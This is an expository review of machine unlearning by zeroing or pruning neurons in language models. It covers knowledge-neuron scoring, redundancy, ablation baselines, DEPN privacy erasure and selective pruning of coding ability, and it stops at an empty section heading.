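# Removing knowledge from neural networks by zeroing neurons: how the neurons are chosen and what the choice shows about storage

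## Neurons, zeroing and the two tests of a selection

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses some chosen knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. Interest in it has grown with large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections and pick up private details, copyrighted passages and harmful material from them. Privacy law adds to the interest, and *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points to the "right to be forgotten" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The obvious remedy, retraining from scratch without the offending text, costs far too much to repeat for every request.

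Unlearning experiments use two sets of examples. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. Li and colleagues write the usual goal as a single quantity to minimise over the model's parameters θ:

−L_f(θ) + λ L_r(θ)

Here L_f is the model's error on the forget set, L_r is its error on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of retention relative to forgetting. Most methods pursue this goal by training the model further. A smaller group scores neurons by their importance to the forget set, sets the highest-scoring ones to zero and checks what the model can no longer do. If zeroing a few neurons removes a fact and little else, that is also evidence about where the network stored the fact. The strength of that evidence depends on what zeroing does and on how the experimenter tests the selection.

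### What zeroing a neuron deletes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. A stack of blocks updates these vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. By the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. For a vector x, such a layer computes

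FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ + b, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The vector kᵢ contains the input weights of neuron i, and x · kᵢ is large when x points in a similar direction. The function f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result mᵢ is the neuron's activation, which multiplies the neuron's output weights vᵢ. Many models omit the constant vector b. The model then adds the layer's output to x. A neuron here is one component of the hidden vector (m₁, …, mₙ) together with its input and output weights.

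Geva and colleagues compared a neuron's input weights to a key in a memory and its output weights to the value stored under that key. The model they studied had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 65,536 in all. One neuron in layer 13 activated most strongly on text that ended in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

Zeroing neuron i means setting mᵢ to zero, which deletes the term mᵢvᵢ and leaves every other term in that layer unchanged. Setting the output weights vᵢ to zero has the same effect. So does setting the input weights to zero if the neuron has no input bias, because f(0) = 0 for the usual choices of f.

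Most recent models use a gated version of the layer, described in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025). Each neuron has two sets of input weights, and each set gives a weighted sum of x. One sum passes through a nonlinear function and is then multiplied by the other to give the neuron's activation. The activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. The neuron's contribution is still one number multiplied by one output vector, so zeroing it still deletes one term from the layer's output.

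Part of the deleted term's effect on the prediction can be calculated. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed that the term multiplies the unnormalised probability of each word w by exp(e_w · mᵢvᵢ), where e_w is the vector the model uses to score that word. Zeroing removes this factor, but the calculation covers only the direct effect. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the altered vector, so the combined effect of two deletions on the final answer need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

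A single term also rarely determines the answer. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input gave non-zero activations to 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's whole output favoured a word that none of its neurons favoured alone.

### Single-neuron scores and joint scores

The most literal measure of importance is the rise in error on the forget set when a set S of neurons goes to zero:

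score(S) = error with S zeroed − error of the intact model

When S contains one neuron, this is a single-neuron score. Researchers often replace it with a measure that takes less compute, such as the size of the activation or integrated gradients (a sum of slopes, explained in the next section). They then rank the neurons and select the top k. A joint score is computed for several neurons together. Examples are a mask learned over many neurons at once and the score of a neuron path, which is a set of neurons chosen layer by layer.

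Measuring every group of neurons directly is impractical, since a model with 65,536 neurons has about 2.1 billion pairs alone. This is why single-neuron scores are so common, even though they can mislead. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) argues that removing units one at a time gives almost no information about how a group works together. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) found the same problem in language models in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* Ranking neurons by the damage from zeroing each one alone did not identify the most damaging group.

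### Two tests that can disagree

There are two ways to test the neurons that a scoring rule selects. The removal test zeroes them and measures what the model loses, which shows whether the selection is necessary. The keep-only test zeroes all the other neurons and measures what the model retains, which shows whether the selection is sufficient.

A good selection will not necessarily pass both tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* about a closely related technique, in which the experimenter overwrites activations with values from another prompt. They write that necessity and sufficiency are usually not complements, and that neither implies the other. This also applies to zeroing, because removing a selection is the same as keeping only its complement, and the two tests therefore examine the model in different states.

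A toy model with two neurons shows the disagreement. Let their activations be a and b, both equal to 1, and let the output be

y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The intact model gives y = 1. Zeroing a gives y = 1 − (1)(0) = 1, and zeroing b gives the same result. Zeroing both gives y = 0, so each neuron is a backup for the other. The table compares this arrangement with one in which both neurons must be active and one in which each supplies half of the output.

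| Arrangement | Formula | Intact | a zeroed | b zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperating | ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | (a + b)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Suppose that a scoring rule selects only a. In the redundant model, a looks irrelevant in the removal test because removing it causes no loss, but it looks like the whole mechanism in the keep-only test because keeping it alone preserves the full output. The results are reversed in the cooperating model, because removing a destroys the output and keeping only a produces no output.

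Single-neuron scores fail in the redundant case because each neuron scores zero, although the pair scores 1. Gradients also fail, since the slope of y with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero while b is active.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built the same "OR" arrangement into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and tried three kinds of search on it. A gradient estimate found neither head. A greedy search and a learned mask each found one head, and which one depended on the search order or on the mask's starting values. The mask was trained to preserve the output with as few parts as possible, so training favoured dropping the second copy. For unlearning, this means that a selection found this way can pass the keep-only test perfectly, yet zeroing it can leave the knowledge intact.

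Larger models contain similar structures. Chen and colleagues studied connections between components of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, as it completed sentences with the right name. Removing one connection from an OR group barely changed the output. The connections in such a group nearly always came from components with the same function. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the finding does not establish how often one neuron can compensate for the loss of another.

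The keep-only test zeroes nearly every neuron in the model, including those used for grammar and formatting, so a model that fails it may have lost the ability to answer any question. Failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was stored outside the selected neurons, though success is still informative.

### What the curves should look like

To draw a top-k curve, experimenters repeat the test for many values of k, the number of neurons removed or kept, and plot performance against k. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a 2018 study of image classifiers and other small networks, explains such curves by arguing that the more a network relies on a few directions in its activations, the faster accuracy falls as the experimenter removes them.

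Different kinds of storage would produce different curves. Imagine a model has 1,000 neurons and a scoring rule ranks them correctly. In localised storage, ten neurons each supply a tenth of the performance on some fact. In distributed storage, all 1,000 neurons supply a thousandth each. In redundant storage, the model has two copies of the fact, and either is enough, but each copy needs all ten of its own neurons. The ranking lists one copy's neurons before the other's.

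| Storage | 10 removed | 11 removed | 500 removed | Only 10 kept | Only 500 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distributed | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Redundant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If knowledge is localised, the removal curve drops immediately and the keep-only curve rises just as fast. If it is distributed, both curves change gradually. If it is stored redundantly, the removal curve stays flat and then drops sharply, while the keep-only curve reaches full performance early.

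The ranking also affects these curves. If it alternates between the two redundant copies, removing the top two neurons breaks both copies, and the plateau disappears. The keep-only test then has no complete copy until k = 19. If a poor scoring rule orders the neurons of the localised model almost at random, the removal curve slopes as gently as it would for distributed storage. A gentle slope alone therefore cannot show whether the knowledge is spread out or the scores are bad.

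A steep fall in the forget-set curve is better evidence, but it must be compared with a second curve, measured on the retain set. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a few "keystone" neurons in language models whose removal makes performance collapse across tasks. If the selection included these neurons, the forget-set curve would fall steeply, but this would not show where any particular fact was stored.

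Work on making models faster uses a measure similar to the keep-only curve. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest activations, zeroed the rest and measured the highest share they could zero while a model retained 99% of its accuracy. This share was generally higher for larger models. They selected activations separately for each input, so the result concerns how many neurons a model needs for one input and doesn't show whether a fixed set of neurons holds a given piece of knowledge.

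### Why a random selection is the baseline

Zeroing any neurons does some damage, and zeroing more usually does more. A drop in performance therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with the drop from zeroing an equal number of random neurons. In the imaginary model, zeroing k random neurons leaves an average performance of 1 − k/1000 whether storage is localised or distributed. The gap between the ranked curve and the random curve distinguishes the two.

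Disabling selected neurons can have a much larger effect than disabling random ones. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the model's total, for their role in grammar. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%.

A selected edit sometimes works no better than most random edits of the same size. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tests small edits meant to stop models from repeating themselves. In one setting, the selected edit left loops in only 1 of 48 generated texts, but four of five random edits of the same size did at least as well.

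A random set of neurons must at least be the same size as the selected set. A fair one also takes the same number from each layer, because layers differ in how much damage they can absorb. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) also matches the size of the change to each activation, relative to that neuron's normal variation. Random neurons shifted by the same amount produced about 1% of the effect of the selected ones, which rules out the size of the shift as the explanation.

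One random draw is not enough either, because in the localised model above about one in ten random sets of ten neurons would include at least one important neuron. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes this pattern in a real model, where a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model depended on heavily. At the end of training, zeroing the selected neurons did more damage than zeroing any of the 320 random sets for 8 of 16 concepts.

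### Zero or the mean

A neuron's activation may seldom be near zero in normal use, in which case zeroing it gives later layers a value they never received in training. The common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average μᵢ over some collection of text. An activation can be written as mᵢ = μᵢ + (mᵢ − μᵢ), the sum of a constant part and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both parts, whereas mean ablation keeps the constant one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, since general functions such as grammar stay in place. It can work against unlearning, however, because an average taken over the forget set preserves whatever the neuron contributes equally to every example in that set.

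Zeroing a component can harm a model both by removing information and by inserting a misleading value, an effect Li and Janson (2024) call "spoofing" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that hurt the model least. For the median attention head or feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from zeroing those components therefore came from the value zero rather than the loss of information. These components are much larger than neurons, and the proportions may not carry over.

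Fixing units at their mean can hurt a network more than fixing them at zero, as it did in the 2018 study of single directions. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that the better of the two values varied with the layer and the training method.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compares how much accuracy language models lose on a range of grammar tests when units are set to zero and when they are set to their average activation. In five of seven models, including Llama and Mistral, the average activations were almost exactly zero, and the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

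## Knowledge neurons: scoring one neuron at a time by gradients

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They proposed that feed-forward layers store individual facts and that a handful of neurons express each one. To find those neurons, they used gradients to score one neuron at a time, and several unlearning methods have since adopted this score. Researchers still dispute whether it finds stored knowledge.

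### How the score works

Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as a triplet, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into a prompt with a blank: "The capital of Ireland is __". Their model was BERT, a 2018 language model that fills blanks using the text on both sides. Let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when a neuron's activation at the blank is a, and let P′(a) be the slope of that probability. If the neuron's actual activation is ā, its score is

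score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα ≈ (ā/20) × [P′(ā/20) + P′(2ā/20) + … + P′(ā)]

The experimenter raises the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, measures the slope at each step, and multiplies the average slope by the activation. This is integrated gradients applied to a single neuron.

The steps matter because the slope at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the actual activation is 4, and the answer's probability rises by 0.3 per unit until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. The slope at 4 is zero, so scoring by the ordinary gradient would make the neuron look useless. Across the 20 sample points, the slope is 0.3 at half and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.15. The score is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, which is the full amount the neuron adds to the probability.

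That match follows from calculus, because the integral of a slope is the difference between the endpoints. The exact score is therefore P(ā) − P(0), the probability lost by zeroing this neuron alone. Two neurons that back each other up can both score zero, as in the redundant toy model. In practice, though, Dai and colleagues presumably scaled many neurons together, in which case each score also depends on the other neurons. They reported 13.3 seconds per fact for nine prompts, which looks far too fast for 20 separate steps on each of BERT's 36,864 neurons.

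For each prompt, Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They repeated this for several paraphrases of the same fact and kept the neurons that passed for more than a set share of the prompts. This should remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar, which vary between paraphrases. They started the required share at 70% and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

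### What happened in BERT

The experiments used 253,448 prompts covering 27,738 facts in 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth". The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This average is weak evidence of how concentrated storage is, because the researchers had tuned the filter to give between two and five neurons.

The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation instead, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92, so activation mostly picked out neurons that are active on any prompt. The gradient-selected neurons also responded to the relation. The two neurons for Ireland's capital averaged an activation of 6.36 on a sentence describing Dublin as the capital, but only 1.27 on one describing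 it as Ireland's most iconic destination.

Zeroing a fact's neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation cut it by only 1.47%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43. The answer might well remain the model's first choice, so the selected neurons influence it but aren't necessary for it.

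Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. They took the 20 neurons identified most often across a relation's facts and set their output weights to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average error, which is higher when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise for other relations |
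|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

A perplexity of 1,450 is equivalent to guessing among 1,450 equally likely words. BERT therefore predicted birthplaces and occupations poorly even before the erasure, so doubling its perplexity there removed little usable knowledge. Work location is a better case for the method, though it also had the largest side effects. BERT still predicted citizenship better after the erasure than it had predicted any of the other three relations beforehand.

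### DEPN: zeroing neurons to hide private data

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to privacy in *DEPN*. They trained BERT on the Enron emails, a public collection of over 500,000 messages from the energy company's employees, until it had memorised personal details. They then tried to remove 20 phone numbers, 20 names and 100 randomly chosen sentences.

The original score handles one token, but a phone number spans several. Wu and colleagues divided the slope of each token's probability by that probability and summed the results over all the tokens. This sum is the slope of the whole string's log-probability, so the score estimates how much one neuron adds to the log-probability of the private string. To remove several strings at once, they scored the neurons on each string separately and zeroed those that ranked highly for the most strings.

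For phone numbers they measured exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true one)

The rank is the true number's place when the model orders all possible numbers by probability. Each bit of exposure lost doubles this rank. Zeroing 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the total, lowered average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which puts the true number about 60 times further down the list. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11, and the procedure took 2.4% as long as the original training.

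A good deal of the memorised material remained. A BERT that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to each update so that no single example leaves a clear trace, gave an exposure of 3.12, but perplexity was much worse, at 5.43, and it took 75 times as much computing time as DEPN. On the 100 sentences, zeroing raised perplexity from 2.30 to 3.67, while the BERT that had never seen the emails scored 10.05. The leakage measure for names fell from 1.21 to 1.15, but this result is hard to interpret because the measure is an average of reciprocal ranks, which cannot exceed 1 under Wu and colleagues' formula.

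In a comparison with random neurons, exposure started at 15.54. Zeroing 200 random neurons lowered it to 12.48, zeroing the same number chosen by the original knowledge-neuron score lowered it to 10.75, and using DEPN's score lowered it to 9.78. Zeroing random neurons therefore achieved more than half of DEPN's reduction, and choosing neurons by DEPN's score lowered exposure by a further 2.7 bits.

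The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one test, all the phone numbers had followed "Contact me at" in training. Exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt, but only from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at". Wu and colleagues described this as robustness because exposure fell for every prompt, but an attacker who rephrased the request would have recovered most of what the zeroing had hidden.

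Removing many private items at once was even harder. Zeroing 2,000 neurons to remove 1,000 items lowered average exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03 and raised perplexity to 3.81. The method worked better in the larger model, BERT-large, where zeroing 400 neurons cut exposure by 58%, compared with 38% for the standard model.

### Choosing which neurons to retrain

Two methods from 2025 use neuron scores to decide where to train the model further, and that training does the unlearning. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) adapts DEPN's score to models that generate text from left to right. It adds up each neuron's score over the forget set and selects the neurons that score above a chosen fraction of the highest score in their layer. The published formula uses the model's error instead of the answer's probability, which reverses the sign, so a neuron that supports the unwanted answer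 gets a negative score.

They then trained the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set, using an optimiser that adjusts each step to the estimated curvature of the error. Only the selected neurons could change in the feed-forward layers, but the attention layers stayed trainable throughout, so SIMU does not confine unlearning to the selected neurons.

The baseline was the same training without the restriction. The first benchmark was TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. The table gives the share of exact answers.

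| Model and method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unrestricted | 10.25% | 72.25% |
| LLaMA2-7B, SIMU | 20% | 78.00% |
| OLMo-1B, unrestricted | 22.75% | 78.00% |
| OLMo-1B, SIMU | 10.25% | 75.50% |

The restriction protected retained knowledge but weakened forgetting in the larger model, and did the reverse in the smaller one. The results favour SIMU more clearly on LUME, a second benchmark with creative texts, invented personal details and real documents. Both methods reduced LLaMA2-7B's knowledge score on the forget set to zero, but its score on the retain set was 0.71 with SIMU and 0.62 without the restriction. SIMU was compared with unrestricted training, not with training an equally large random set of neurons, so the gain may come as much from changing fewer weights as from changing the right ones.

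The other method, KLUE, appears in *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses "superficial unlearning", in which a method leaves connected knowledge in place or accidentally removes unrelated knowledge. For instance, a model that no longer names a person's employer might still give the address of that person's office. KLUE finds knowledge neurons with a regularised version of such a score, meant to isolate neurons that respond to the fact in context, and updates only those neurons. It also trains on selected examples that the model has not yet forgotten. Yang and colleagues found that KLUE handled connected knowledge better than existing methods.

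The original score is also still used outside unlearning. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias, then strengthens those neurons to make a model less biased.

### Do the neurons hold knowledge or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They used sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search returned one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". It returned the plural neuron for every pairing of a plural determiner with a noun. These neurons were in the same top layers as the ones for facts, and the search localised them with a sharpness in the same range.

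Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but is not itself plural. Niu and colleagues inferred that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

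They also found that zeroing seldom changed the model's choice. Across four grammar tests, it reduced the share of correct choices by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cited earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons changed the answer to the intended new one in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The second finding is more damaging for unlearning, because a model that still prefers the right answer has not forgotten it. The grammar result is a weaker argument against storage, since it shows that the search does not single out facts, but a layer could hold both facts and word patterns in the same form. The argument against storage therefore depends largely on what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues required a change to one fact to carry over to logically equivalent statements, and they tested this with ROME, a different method that rewrites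 feed-forward weights. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. A fact stored in only one direction does not meet their definition of knowledge, but its location may still matter to someone who wants to delete a phone number.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Backup neurons would explain why zeroing so rarely changes the answer. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, called them degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can do the same job. In their example, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 makes little difference, but suppressing all five removes the answer. Each set may also serve other facts, so neither is only a backup.

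Testing every subset of n neurons would take about 2ⁿ trials, so the search covered only pairs. It first kept the knowledge neurons whose removal alone had little effect, then kept the pairs of these whose joint removal had a large effect. Because the procedure selects pairs by the behaviour that defines degeneracy, it can find examples but is a poor way to measure how common they are. It may also miss the clearest cases, because neurons that back each other up perfectly score near zero and would never become candidates.

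Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, went beyond pairs. They grouped knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them, then kept the stable groups that could each produce the answer when active. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. Suppressing more neurons should do more damage in any case, but the loss stayed small until the last group was suppressed, as expected if the groups store the fact redundantly. With groups formed by k-means, a standard clustering method, the two losses were similar, at 34.42% and 38.86%.

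### Different neurons for different questions

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, questioned the assumption behind the paraphrase filter. If a fact has its own neurons, different wordings of the question should lead to the same ones. For each fact, they calculated what share of the neurons selected for any wording were selected for more than one. They called a fact inconsistent if this share fell below a threshold.

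In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three scoring methods tested. Under each method, only 15% to 18% of facts were consistent. Even for those facts, only 16% to 19% of the neurons recurred on average, compared with 3% for inconsistent facts. But all three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so a shared weakness could account for part of the disagreement.

The table shows a more direct test, in which the selected neurons' weights were set to zero to erase inconsistent facts from LLaMA3-8B. The first three columns score how well the erasure worked on the question itself, how well it worked on rewordings of the question, and how well it left answers to unrelated questions undisturbed. Higher is better in all three.

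| Neurons zeroed | Same question | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with consistently high scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording of a question had almost no effect on the other wordings, much as phone numbers that DEPN had erased reappeared under new prompts. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings affected more of the questions but doubled the model's perplexity.

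Chen and colleagues concluded that neurons belong to a question rather than to a fact, and that attention helps to select them. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a question, the activations of that question's neurons fell, while those of neurons for other wordings changed little. This account leaves room for knowledge neurons. Chen and colleagues defended the neuron as the most natural unit of study and the easiest to test, and proposed a better way to choose among neurons:

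score = β₁ × (mean across wordings) − β₂ × (standard deviation across wordings)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the balance between a high score and a steady one. As the last row of the table shows, this method avoids most of the damage and works on far more rewordings, but the erasure succeeds only about a third of the time.

### Tests from 2026

Researchers still disagree about what the work on knowledge neurons and fact editing shows. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats it as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, while *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes the doubts about whether such interventions locate knowledge at all. Two new experiments support different conclusions.

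*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the knowledge-neuron score to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. Balogh had already identified 27 neurons there that respond to general conditions, such as how predictable the next word is. Across 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons belonged to this group, against 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of them appeared for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh concluded that these neurons route information that attention has already supplied, and that a high score indicates influence rather than storage.

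The formula does not easily explain the rise. Zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability, so the opposite result for the group must come from interactions between the neurons or from a difference in how Balogh computed the ranking. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns more generally that gradients are a local proxy and that later computation can offset the effect they predict. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small model. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons there store facts.

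Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found better evidence for localisation, using a different score. They looked for neurons tied to a person or place rather than to a single fact. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran varied prompts about it through a model and standardised every neuron's activation against generic text. They then ranked the neurons by

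stability = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of activation)

which favours neurons that respond strongly and steadily whatever the prompt asks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron lay in the first six layers for 99% of entities. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, and left recall about Donald Trump at 0.996. Similar treatment produced a selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities.

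Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, gave the placeholder the average internal state of many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the other six models.

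These neurons seem to signal to later layers which person a question is about, while the facts about that person may be stored elsewhere. Removing one would affect everything the model knows about the person, which suits a request to forget that person but not a request to forget one detail. Multiplying an activation by −3 is a harsher intervention than zeroing it, because it adds a reversed and enlarged copy of the neuron's output to the model's state. Some of the lost recall may come from that misleading signal, so the experiment does not establish how much the model would forget if the neuron were set to zero.

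## Selective pruning: comparing a neuron's activity on two datasets

The knowledge-neuron score needs gradients for every fact. Measuring activity takes much less computation, but the most active neurons in BERT were mostly ones that respond to any prompt. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) avoided this problem with a method they call selective pruning, which measures each neuron's activity on two datasets and removes the neurons that are much more active on one than on the other. They also targeted something broader than a fact, mainly a model's ability to predict computer code, while trying to keep its ability to predict other text.

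### Four measures of activity

Most feed-forward neurons have an activation near zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treated zero as the default and measured a neuron's importance by how far its activation is from zero. They tried four measures: frequency (the share of tokens with a positive activation), mean absolute value, root mean square and standard deviation. Two neurons with the same average activation can score differently on these measures.

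| Activations on four tokens | Frequency | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 25% | 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The root mean square gives extra weight to rare, large activations. The standard deviation is zero for a neuron with a constant, nonzero activation, which carries no information about the input. But zeroing that neuron would still change the layer's output.

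The choice of measure mattered little for feed-forward neurons in OPT, a family of Meta language models, but it mattered substantially in Galactica, Meta's models for scientific text. Mean absolute value was the most reliable overall, so Pochinkov and Schoots used it for their main results. They based each score on 100,000 next-token predictions. Larger samples made the pruning more precise but proportionally slower.

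### The ratio, worked for three neurons

A neuron's score is its importance on the forget set divided by its importance on the retain set:

score(n) = I_forget(n) / (I_retain(n) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The table applies the formula to the mean absolute activations of three invented neurons, with code as the forget set and general text as the retain set.

| Neuron | Activity on code | Activity on general text | Score with ε = 0 | Score with ε = 0.01 |
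|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 1.8 |

Neuron B is the most active on code, but its score is low because it is almost as active on everything else. Neuron A is the kind of neuron the method is meant to find. Neuron C is nearly silent on both datasets, so removing it would probably change very little, yet it ranks first when ε is zero. The ranking of quiet neurons therefore depends heavily on ε, which is not a property of the model.

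The score also leaves out the neuron's output weights and the correct answer. Unlike a gradient score, it shows only that the neuron is more active on one kind of text, so only pruning the neuron can show whether it matters.

### Pruning in rounds

Pochinkov and Schoots removed the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons by setting their input weights, output weights and biases to zero. They then measured activity again in the pruned model, recalculated every score and removed another 2%, continuing until no neurons remained after 50 rounds. They recalculated because backup parts of a model can take over from the parts that were pruned.

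Recalculating the scores brought no benefit in the early rounds. Pruning OPT-1.3B using only the original scores gave slightly better results at first, though the difference was close to statistical error. Later, with the fixed ranking, accuracy on code strangely rose as more neurons were removed.

### Removing the ability to code

The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, minus the material labelled as coming from GitHub. The experiments covered OPT, Galactica, Pythia (a family of models from the research group EleutherAI) and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT). In every case, accuracy fell further on the forget set than on the retain set.

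In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, pruning until accuracy on general text had fallen by 5% reduced accuracy on code by about 35%. Continuing until accuracy on code had fallen by 80% reduced general accuracy by about 20%. Coding accuracy therefore fell about seven points for each point of general accuracy in the first stage, and only about three after that. The neurons pruned first were the most specialised, but a model that has lost 35% of its accuracy on code still predicts about two-thirds of the code tokens it used to get right. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on general text had doubled.

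Two abilities are easier to separate when they differ more. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. In image classifiers, birds separated well from everything else. In a test on single image classes, accuracy on mushrooms fell from 94.7% to 3.0%, while accuracy on the other classes went from 89.8% to 89.5%.

Code contains many spaces, line breaks and brackets, so a model could lose a lot of accuracy on code just by failing to predict these. To test for this, Pochinkov and Schoots ignored the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten best guesses. The pruning looked slightly more selective by this measure, so the damage went beyond spacing and punctuation. They left open whether they had removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

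### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

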